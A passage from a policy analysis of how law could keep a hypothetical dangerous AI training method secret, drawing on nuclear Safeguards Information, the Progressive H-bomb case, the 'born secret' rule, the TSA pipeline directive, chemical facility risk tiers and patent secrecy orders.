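| Sensitive Security Information | Transport security, including pipelines | A need to know |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Security of chemical plants | A need to know and a short training course |

These categories can still impose legal duties on readers. The nuclear rules on Safeguards Information apply to anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" it, with or without a licence, so a consultant who gets a copy has to protect it too.

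This kind of category would let an AI regulator brief a laboratory's engineers sooner than it could get them clearances. But its lighter checks suit information that is much less useful outside one site, such as a guard schedule. The recipe for Method M would be useful to any builder with enough chips, so it probably needs stricter protection.

### What a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. One version covers sabotage that could release radiation, and another covers theft of material usable in a bomb.

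The public version is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to target and may have help from an insider. The details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain Safeguards Information and classified information.

| Public text of 10 CFR 73.1 | Withheld |
|---|---|
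| One group or several, through one entry point or several | The number of attackers |
| Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | The exact weapons and ammunition |
| Bombs in land vehicles and boats | The size of the bombs |

An earlier version of the rule referred to "several persons" and a "small group". The NRC dropped these phrases because they were highly subjective, according to *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the current rule. The new text lists the ways attackers might divide their force. The list shows plants what kinds of attack to plan for without hinting at the total number of attackers.

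The division works because one part is more useful to an attacker than the other. Anyone planning a raid already knows that automatic weapons and car bombs exist, but a planner who learned how many attackers the guards have trained to fight would know how many people to bring.

### From secret orders to a published rule

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC tightened security through orders to its licence holders in February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003. The orders were binding, and the NRC protected them as Safeguards Information. The April 2003 orders changed the design basis threat and required plants to revise their security plans to match.

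The advocacy group Public Citizen and a California community group sued, arguing that the NRC had rewritten a public regulation without the required rulemaking. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to make a rule. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress also ordered the NRC to revise the regulation and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and attacks from the air.

The NRC published its proposal in November 2005 and received 919 comments. About 820 of them called for shields of steel beams and cables, or similar barriers, to stop aircraft. Others suggested how many attackers plants should prepare for, and some argued for about nineteen, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC disagreed, but it could not publish the number it had chosen or fully explain why that number was better.

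Some commenters accused the NRC of secret rulemaking because it had shown the draft guidance to licence holders, at the request of their trade association, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the public. The NRC replied that these readers had the necessary clearance and a need to know, and that it had accepted no private comments on the rule. It also argued that people did not need to see the protected documents to comment usefully on how strong a plant's defences should be.

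The nuclear industry raised a different objection. It wanted the NRC to incorporate the protected documents into the rule by reference, so that the agency could not change them without consulting the companies. The NRC refused, partly because incorporation might have forced it to disclose them. The agency insisted that the public rule contained every legal requirement and that the protected documents were guidance and "not legally enforceable". It could therefore update them after a new threat review without another rulemaking, as long as the changes stayed within the scope of the public text.

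The final rule took effect in April 2007. Although the protected details are labelled "guidance", they affect what a plant must do. The operator uses them to write a security plan, the NRC reviews the plan, and the licence requires the operator to follow it. Mock attacks then test whether the guards can carry out the plan.

### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

Public Citizen, the Californian group and the state of New York challenged the new rule, mainly because it did not require plants to defend against air attacks. The NRC had limited the rule to threats that a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against, and private guards cannot use anti-aircraft missiles.

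The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The challengers had also argued that the NRC improperly relied on information the public could not see. The court answered that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the agency to withhold Safeguards Information, and that the general law on administrative procedure exempts information that another statute protects. An AI regulator would need a similar statute, because the court relied on the powers Congress had given the NRC.

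Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with the majority about secrecy but dissented on air attacks. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies, which found that an aircraft was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to cause a dangerous release of radiation. Thomas objected that this finding contradicted every study in the record, including some the NRC had commissioned. A court that defers to an agency on technical questions has little chance of catching an error if the agency's best evidence is secret.

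The case supports a secret ban less than it first appears to. The challengers wanted stricter rules for other people, and nobody faced punishment for breaking a requirement they couldn't read, since the plants had the protected documents. The NRC had also denied that those documents were binding. An AI regulator could not easily do the same if only a protected document forbade using signal A with data of type B.

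### The pipeline directive

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tried a restricted standard for pipelines and abandoned it after a year. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline, and drivers in several states ran short of petrol. TSA responded with two emergency directives. The first, which DHS made public, required about 100 operators to report cyber incidents and appoint a security coordinator. The second, in July, ordered specific technical protections. DHS limited it to people with a need to know, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021).

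The operators had the text, but many found that it did not fit their systems. In a joint letter that August, GPA Midstream (2021) and other pipeline trade associations argued that normal consultation would have resolved many of the problems. They accepted that TSA might need to protect parts of the text, but suggested it could consult companies in other ways. They also complained that TSA had not shared the intelligence behind the deadlines.

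The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, nearly four per operator. One security executive told The Record that the directive was full of "kitchen sink requirements that just didn't apply to pipeline environments". TSA reported that no operator had notified it of a disruption caused by the requirements.

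In July 2022 TSA replaced the detailed instructions with four security outcomes and published the text. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) lists them: separating office networks from the systems that run the pipeline, controlling access, monitoring for attacks, and installing security updates promptly. Each operator now submits its own plan for achieving these outcomes to TSA for approval. The plans remain protected. The arrangement was still in force in January 2026, when TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimated that the paperwork took about 100 operators 80,231 hours a year, or roughly 800 each.

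It is hard to know how much of the trouble came from secrecy. The first version was also rushed and very prescriptive, and TSA could have consulted operators under confidentiality rules. But secrecy did keep outside engineers from reading the text and pointing out its mistakes.

The solution would be hard to apply to Method M. A pipeline company wants to keep hackers out and employs people who know how, so TSA could publish the goal and leave the methods to the company. An honest laboratory that does not know A and B are dangerous together cannot write a plan to avoid combining them. The regulator could instead ask each laboratory to submit the configurations it intends to use and reject the forbidden ones. The regulator would then not have to describe Method M to a company that had never considered it, although a company that proposed it would learn something from the refusal.

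### Chemical plants and their risk tiers

Starting in 2007, DHS told chemical plants how dangerous it considered them but did not fully explain how it had decided. DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) set public performance standards for security and created the protected category for chemical plants. A public appendix listed more than 300 chemicals, and a plant that held enough of any one had 60 days to fill in an online survey. DHS used the answers to decide whether to place the plant in one of four risk tiers. Plants in higher tiers needed stronger security.

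CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a fact sheet from the DHS agency that later ran the programme, lists many of the factors, including the chemical's toxicity, the number of people living nearby and whether storage tanks are underground. It does not give their weights, because much of the method was "sensitive and/or classified". A plant manager could see which changes might lower the plant's tier, but could not calculate the resulting tier.

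Plants therefore had little chance of finding the method's mistakes. An early error forced DHS to reassign hundreds of plants. In 2013 DHS began a full review with a panel of experts from industry, universities and government, and Sandia National Laboratories later checked the replacement method. When DHS tried the new method on 8,000 new surveys, 51% of the plants moved from one tier to another, 35% stayed in the same tier, 5% entered the tiers and 5% left them, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog. Some plants had probably changed their stocks since their previous survey, but the figures suggest that the old method had put many plants in the wrong tier for years. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023.

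An AI regulator could copy the survey. Anyone planning a training run above D FLOP would answer the same forty questions about data, training signals and model design, and the regulator would reply "proceed" or "wait for review". Only a few of the questions would matter for Method M, and applicants would not know which. Experience with chemical plants suggests that cleared outside experts should check the scoring before the regulator uses it, since applicants cannot check it themselves.

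### Watch lists for drug ingredients

Makers of illegal drugs need industrial chemicals, and governments publish lists of the ones they control. Traffickers can use those lists to see which chemicals to avoid. After governments placed one ingredient of amphetamine under international control in 2014, traffickers moved to closely related chemicals, and governments had to control two of those in 2019 and 2020.

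Authorities therefore keep a second kind of list, of chemicals that are still legal but that traffickers have started to use. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, gives such a list to governments, which can pass it to companies they trust. The European Union has its own list for voluntary monitoring, which national authorities distribute to chemical firms without publishing it. Firms that receive these lists can still sell the chemicals, but the authorities ask them to watch for and report strange orders, such as one from a new customer who pays cash for a tonne of something that few industries use.

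Outsiders can't easily tell how many deliveries these lists have stopped. The lists don't prevent traffickers from switching to a new chemical, and a 2020 European Commission evaluation found that such substitutes remained a problem for the EU's controls. But the lists let authorities act before a formal ban is ready, and a mistaken entry does little harm because it only prompts a question or a report.

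The nearest equivalent to a chemical supplier in AI is a company that rents out chips. A regulator could privately ask the largest cloud providers to report customers who plan unusually large runs with certain kinds of data. The request would not have to mention signal A, and being reported would not itself be an offence. This approach is limited mainly because cloud providers often can't see what data their customers use.

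### Courts and standards with legal effect

Courts in Europe and the United States have recently made it easier for the public to read technical standards that laws rely on. Private organisations write most of these standards and sell copies to pay for the work. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal materials online, has argued for years that people should not have to pay to read the law.

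In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group asked the European Commission for four standards, mostly about chemicals in toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation, its product is legally presumed to comply with that legislation. The Court held that this legal effect makes such standards part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the commercial interest in selling them.

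The American counterpart is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in September 2023. Three standards organisations had sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement. The court ruled that posting standards without charge was fair use when the government had incorporated them into law. The ruling protects people who republish a standard they already have, but does not order the government to release one.

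Neither case involved a security secret. In the EU, a stronger public interest in disclosure overrides the exception for commercial interests, but not the one for public security. A drafter could therefore still withhold a standard on Method M for security reasons. But the standard might not be enforceable against individuals, because the Court of Justice held in *Heinrich* (2009) that an unpublished annex could not bind them. A harmonised standard would be a particularly poor place for the details, since the system is built on the assumption that any manufacturer can get a copy.

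US law leaves slightly more room for restricted standards. An agency can incorporate a document into a regulation without printing it if the document is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. A regulator could argue that a standard delivered to every licensed laboratory meets that test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose not to take that risk, and an AI regulator would be safer writing the binding duty into the public rule and each company's licence.

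### A protected standard for licensed laboratories

For a few licensed laboratories, the arrangement might look like this:

A public rule can require licensed developers to follow a training plan that the regulator has approved and that prevents the training runs a protected standard identifies as dangerous. The protected standard can then specify those runs as any above C FLOP that apply training signal A to data of type B.

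Each laboratory would name a few reviewers to read the standard, write the plan and check every run above D FLOP. Other engineers would submit their configurations to the reviewers and get a yes or no. If a laboratory carried out a forbidden run, the regulator could show that the laboratory had broken a plan its own staff wrote.

The NRC's protected documents, however, describe attacks that other people might make on a plant, which its operator has no reason to carry out. A standard on Method M describes something the laboratory itself could do, and may give it an ability it did not have before. If only one of ten licensed companies knows about Method M, sending the standard to all ten would show its nine competitors how to use it.

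The regulator can reduce this problem by hiding Method M in a wider class, just as a public ban can. It could forbid all 24 combinations of six signals and four data types, instead of only A with B. Ten laboratories could probably avoid these combinations without much loss, and could ask for an exception if they needed one. A broad entry would also do less damage if it leaked.

### Why it fails for unlicensed developers

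The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose that each reader has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the standard in a given year, independently of the others. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

In a hypothetical case with ten laboratories and six readers at each, the chance of a leak within a year is about 6%. If the regulator sent the standard to 5,000 companies with two readers each, a leak would be practically certain. No plausible level of care would keep a document secret among 10,000 people for long. The nuclear and pipeline rules each apply to around a hundred facilities or fewer.

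A protected standard, like other licensing schemes, therefore suits a method that only the largest developers can afford to run. If C is low enough for a start-up or a university group, the regulator could require a licence for every run of that size, but it would then have to either share the standard with thousands of licence holders or decide their applications without showing it to them.

An unlicensed developer can read only the public rule, which in this design does not describe the danger. The developer may run Method M by accident, or discover what it does and publish the result. A duty to protect the standard would not prevent that publication if it applied only to people who had received the document.

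## Automatic secrecy for private discoveries: the nuclear "born secret" rule

US nuclear weapons law treats certain information, called Restricted Data, as secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside government. This principle, which lawyers call the "born secret" rule, also binds people who discover a secret without receiving a restricted document. Only one court has closely examined whether the government can use the rule to stop a publication. It sided with the government, but the information still became public.

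### What counts as Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Mark and Scher, the 1954 act opened nuclear research to industry and added weapon design to the definition. Restricted Data now means "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only what the government has declassified. Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be.

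Under the U.S. Code, anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data for either purpose, the maximum is ten years. Both penalties apply even if the person obtained the information lawfully. Under section 2280, the Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who "is about to engage" in a violation.

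These provisions restrict disclosure, and a separate section forbids private persons to make or possess atomic weapons. An AI law would also need both a secrecy rule and a ban on use, because otherwise a developer who discovered Method M and told nobody could still legally use it.

Section 2162 of the U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy, which took over this work from the commission, to keep reviewing which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department must also agree to the publication of data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the President settles any dispute.

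The department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), list seven points to weigh before classifying something new. They include whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether the public would benefit from reading it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, officials must not classify it. The rules also let officials classify a combination of facts that are each harmless alone. A drafter would want the same power for the combination of A with B.

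Officials apply these rules using classification guides, which list specific facts and whether each is secret. Because such a list would help a weapons designer decide what to study, many guides are themselves classified, and agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know. The department gives the public only broad presumptions, such as that detailed weapon designs are secret and that mathematics and basic physics are not. Anyone who wants to publish material that might contain Restricted Data must first submit it for review.

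### *United States v. The Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading public sources and interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. He wrote the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland and his editors believed that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

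In February 1979 the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. According to the judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government disputed this, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, swore that the design in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature. The government also argued that it didn't matter whether the facts could be found elsewhere, because a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with that of earlier publications.

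Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" in building a hydrogen bomb, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since the work takes a large industry and skilled scientists. As an example, he cited French physicists in the 1930s who left out of an equation the fact that neutrons released by fission can cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year, although the idea seems elementary now. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test.

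He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it, however, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after the two sides did not both agree to the mediation he proposed. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

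The argument's weakness, which matters for AI, is that it could justify suppressing almost anything about a sufficiently dangerous technology. By its logic, even a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome outweighs any damage to free speech. The disclosure test for Method M at least requires someone to estimate how much publication would change the odds of that outcome.

### How the information came out

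According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the injunction covered "any information designated by the Secretary of Energy as Restricted Data" in the article. But the lawsuit had already confirmed the most useful fact about the article, that Morland had got the design right. The judge's public opinion quoted Bethe's statement that the manuscript described "the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons". In April, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's court filings had revealed this, and the Energy Department classified their letter.

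The experts also disagreed in their affidavits about what was secret. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reprints the affidavits with the censors' deletions. One expert swore that a topic whose name the censors had removed was "in every thermodynamics or statistical mechanics text studied by physics students".

Other people soon repeated Morland's research. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said in a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that the court order forbade him even to say whether Manning's article was accurate. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where staff had put it by mistake.

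Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got a restraining order against one of them, the student-run *Daily Californian*. But on 16 September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed the whole letter, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account.

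A federal appeals court had heard the magazine's appeal three days earlier. The government dropped the case before the court ruled, because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No higher court has decided whether the born secret rule is constitutional, and Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. That may reflect the difficulty of making the materials more than the value of the secret.

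### The "no comment" policy

In the *Progressive* case, the government could not suppress the article without confirming its contents. Its rules for less public situations avoid this problem by requiring silence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm, add to, or comment on the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret. A leak does not automatically declassify the information, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the leak is credible enough.

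Under such a policy, an AI regulator would not ask a website to remove a post suggesting training with A on B, since the request would confirm the rumour. Officials would also have to refuse to comment on false posts, including absurd ones they would like to correct.

Under a policy of silence, however, an engineer who has read the annex could not warn a friend at another laboratory who was about to try A on B, and the post would stay online. A regulator might therefore make a quiet request when an author seems willing to cooperate and few people have read the post, and stay silent once others have copied it. *The Progressive* would not cooperate, so a quiet request failed and the government had to choose between silence and a public lawsuit.

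Asking authors to submit papers for review does not avoid the problem, because an author who gets a paper back with one paragraph deleted learns which paragraph mattered. A company can learn from a refused advance ruling in much the same way.

### Private research on uranium enrichment

Companies have resisted government secrecy less than journalists have. In the 1960s several American firms worked on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter form of uranium needed for most reactors and for uranium bombs. Centrifuge plants use much less electricity than the government's plants did at the time, so they are easier to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission feared that the technology would spread, and in 1967 it stopped the private work. The government owned every enrichment plant in the country, so the companies had little to gain from resisting.

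The decision could not stop research abroad. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, later took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. A US rule on Method M would have the same limitation, since a laboratory in another country could discover the method and publish it.

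Australian scientists developed SILEX, a laser enrichment process, in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) that parts of the process were Restricted Data, although private researchers had produced them. The owners did not contest the decision, and an official described the process of classification as "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy. The owners had reason to cooperate because they hoped the technology would be used in the United States, where an enrichment plant needs a federal licence. Secrecy News later learned of at least one other private case, involving a similar laser technology.

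By then the rule had become less automatic than its nickname suggests. Public interest groups had objected to the idea that the government could classify private work. In response, the Department of Energy decided in 1998 that only its Secretary or Deputy Secretary could classify it, in writing and with a public notice. The current rules keep these requirements, but the notice does not have to reveal any details.

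Even a short notice confirms that the government takes a discovery seriously. The SILEX notice probably did little harm, because the process was already publicly known by name. If the government announced that an AI laboratory had produced restricted information in March, competitors would know the laboratory had found something and could look at what its researchers had been publishing until then. An AI regulator could instead publish the number of such decisions once a year, without naming the companies.

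### Would researchers know that they had found a secret?

A physicist who designs a bomb knows that the work concerns a bomb. Someone who trains a model with A on B may have no idea that the result is dangerous, so a born secret rule for AI is harder to define. A rule covering "all data concerning" the training of powerful models would make most of the field secret, while a rule that named A and B would publish the method. The drafter could define the information by its result instead:

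> Information on how to train a model with ability Z is restricted from the moment anyone produces it. Anyone who produces it must report it to the regulator and may not disclose it to others without permission.

Like a ban on the result, this wording reveals only that Z is possible. It works for a researcher who trains a model, tests it and finds Z, but someone who publishes a small experiment with A and B without testing for Z has no way of knowing that the rule applies. Judge Warren found that the nuclear definition was not too vague, but a court considering fair notice might find that this one is.

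Article IX of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It also relies on reporting. Each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of restricted research. A national agency would keep researchers in neighbouring fields informed of which categories to avoid. Persuading people to report would be the hard part, since a researcher who does may lose the right to publish the best result of their career. Compensation might help, and inventors under patent secrecy orders can already claim it.

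The people affected would also be different. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) points out that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI research. Weapons scientists accepted secrecy when they took the job, but most AI researchers never did. Many AI researchers in the United States are also foreign nationals, who normally cannot get the clearance required for access to Restricted Data. If an AI law copied that requirement, a Canadian engineer in California who discovered Method M could lose access to her own notes.

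### AI has no equivalent of uranium

Someone who learns how to design a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make or buy. Mark and Scher expect secrecy to be much harder to enforce for AI, because people can share research from a personal computer and may even be able to start developing a model on one.

If C is high, controlling large numbers of chips could serve some of the same purpose as controlling uranium. If C is low, secrecy is more valuable than it was for the hydrogen bomb but also less likely to last, because many more people can afford to experiment and any of them might find the method by accident.

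### Prior restraint and licensing

Mark and Scher expect a scheme for classifying AI research to lead to classic prior restraints. Those restraints would come from enforcing the classification, not from the label. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, were already classified when newspapers obtained them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court in 1971. The government lost because it had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

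Meeting that standard for an AI method would take hard evidence. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. If the government had trained a model with Method M itself, it could show a judge the test results. It would also have to show that the damage would be immediate, even though a reader would first have to train a model and then use it. If C is low enough for a short run on a few chips, this is easier to argue than it was for a bomb that needs factories.

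The government could instead prosecute people after they publish, but a trial may force it to reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that this is why officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing because judges treat a licence for something that involves speech as an administrative prior restraint. Judges accept such a restraint if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify each refusal. They apply a more lenient test to rules aimed at what a model does than to rules aimed at the ideas it expresses. Even a rule aimed at content might survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training in subjects such as law and conflict resolution, without requiring the government to prove that an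 attack was imminent.

Licensing would not entirely solve the problem for Method M. If the regulator refuses training runs because of a restricted annex, the scheme may fail the requirement of clear standards, since applicants cannot read the standard used to refuse them. The regulator could argue that only the training run needs approval and that running a computer is not speech. That argument would be weaker if the licence also forbade the company to publish what it had learned.

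### Code as speech

Courts may treat a training method differently depending on whether it is a description in a paper, a computer program or a finished model. Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project and that export rules required a licence to share. They say a district court agreed with Bernstein that the program was a form of speech. The appeals court then distinguished code that people read from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case ended before the Supreme Court considered it, so it is not binding.

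Mark and Scher conclude from this that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as an argument. Later courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

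If courts follow this reasoning, the recipe for Method M would have the strongest protection, whether published as an article or as a short program. This is awkward for a secrecy rule, because the recipe is what the government most wants to keep from spreading. The government could more easily restrict the training run or the release of the finished model.

### Models that may already hold secrets

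Zhang and Henderson ask whether an AI model could itself contain Restricted Data. They compare current models with John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. They say the government classified his work. A model with similar knowledge could produce such a design for anyone who asked.

If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as secret. Nobody can reliably filter a model whose weights are public. Zhang and Henderson suggest that those weights, or the part of them that holds the nuclear information, might therefore be born secret, though no court has considered the idea.

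They also warn that developers might have trouble denying that they had "reason to believe" the information would cause harm. Judge Warren seemed to infer this from the danger of the article, and some developers have publicly warned that their models could soon pose nuclear risks. If prosecutors could use such warnings as evidence, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them. An AI statute could avoid this by barring the use of safety warnings as evidence against the companies that issue them.

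As companies use AI models to do research, a secrecy rule for Method M would meet the same difficulty. If a model suggests training with A on B, runs the experiment and finds Z, the company's logs contain restricted information before any employee has read them. Another customer of the same model may get the same suggestion an hour later. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to have their models evaluated before release. But evaluators would have to know Method M to check whether a model can reveal it.

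## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The born secret rule works badly when researchers don't know that they have found a secret. Patent law partly avoids this problem, because US government officials read a description of an invention before issuing a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose what the patent application contains. Each order covers a single application, lasts a year at a time and gives the inventor a right to claim compensation.

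### From application to order

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 now forms sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code. Patent Office staff first compare each application with the Patent Security Category Review List, a classified list of technologies that interest defence agencies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes two versions that the government has released. The 1971 list includes inflatable boats, solar generators and noise devices for psychological warfare. The 2009 list shows only broad headings, such as vehicles and power supply, above blacked-out boxes. Readers can still estimate how many entries each box hides from its size, so a regulator that releases a redacted annex should avoid revealing the length of what it removed.

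If an application matches an entry, the Patent Office shows it to the defence agencies concerned. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires everyone who reads the application to sign a dated acknowledgement. If an agency head believes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order.

A secrecy order stops the government from granting the patent or publishing the application. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes several types, from limits on exports to full classification with secure storage. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent and any claim against the government. Inventors also need a licence to apply abroad before the government has had six months to review their US application.

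An order expires after a year unless the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders continue automatically. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that President Truman's emergency of December 1950 kept orders in force until March 1979. The committee also described a radar-absorbing tile that the Air Force declassified in 1970 but whose patent application remained under a secrecy order until 1975.

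Inventors can ask the Patent Office to lift an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But they may not know which part of the invention caused concern, so it is hard to argue that the agency was wrong.

### How many orders there are

The figures run through fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's counts for 2020 to 2024. The 2025 totals come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web article dated 2024 that includes later figures. *Your patent sucks* (2026), by the patent attorney Hansen, gives the number of private inventors affected in 2025. The last column shows orders on private inventors, who were neither government employees nor contractors.

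| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 totals are consistent with the official count for 2024, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543. In 2024, the Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force requested 113. Over the six years, private inventors received 94 of the 776 new orders, or about 12%.

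In both 2024 and 2025, the government rescinded fewer than 1% of the secrecy orders in force at the start of the year, so annual renewal seems close to automatic. The counts do not show what the orders cover, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them apply to a method of training AI.

### Compensation for enforced silence

An inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for any government use of the invention, but only after the Patent Office finds that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent. The agency that requested the order decides the claim. It can agree to a full settlement or pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can then sue for more.

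The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It heard of 29 claims filed with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. Eight were settled, ten were denied, and most of the others were still pending.

Inventors seeking compensation have most difficulty proving a loss, because they have no sales as evidence if they cannot show a product to customers. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had designed a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force and eventually received $63,000. The court refused to consider their free speech claim because the government had already lifted the secrecy order. But while the order was in force, they would have risked prosecution by arguing the case openly.

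### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 applications. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used wartime records to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The comparison group was 13,131 patents on inventions that officials had reviewed but not made secret.

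Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945. By then, an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with open patents of the same age and technical class, then checked whether longer secrecy made the secret ones do worse.

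Gross found that secrecy reduced later citations to patents by inventors without wartime research contracts. Relative to open patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The missing citations were mostly from inventions three or four years newer, which suggests that secrecy prevented one round of follow-on work but did not permanently stop other inventors from building on the ideas. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

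Firms that had received many orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government contract. Firms that stopped may have invented less or kept more inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms would probably have reacted more strongly if firms had only changed their legal strategy.

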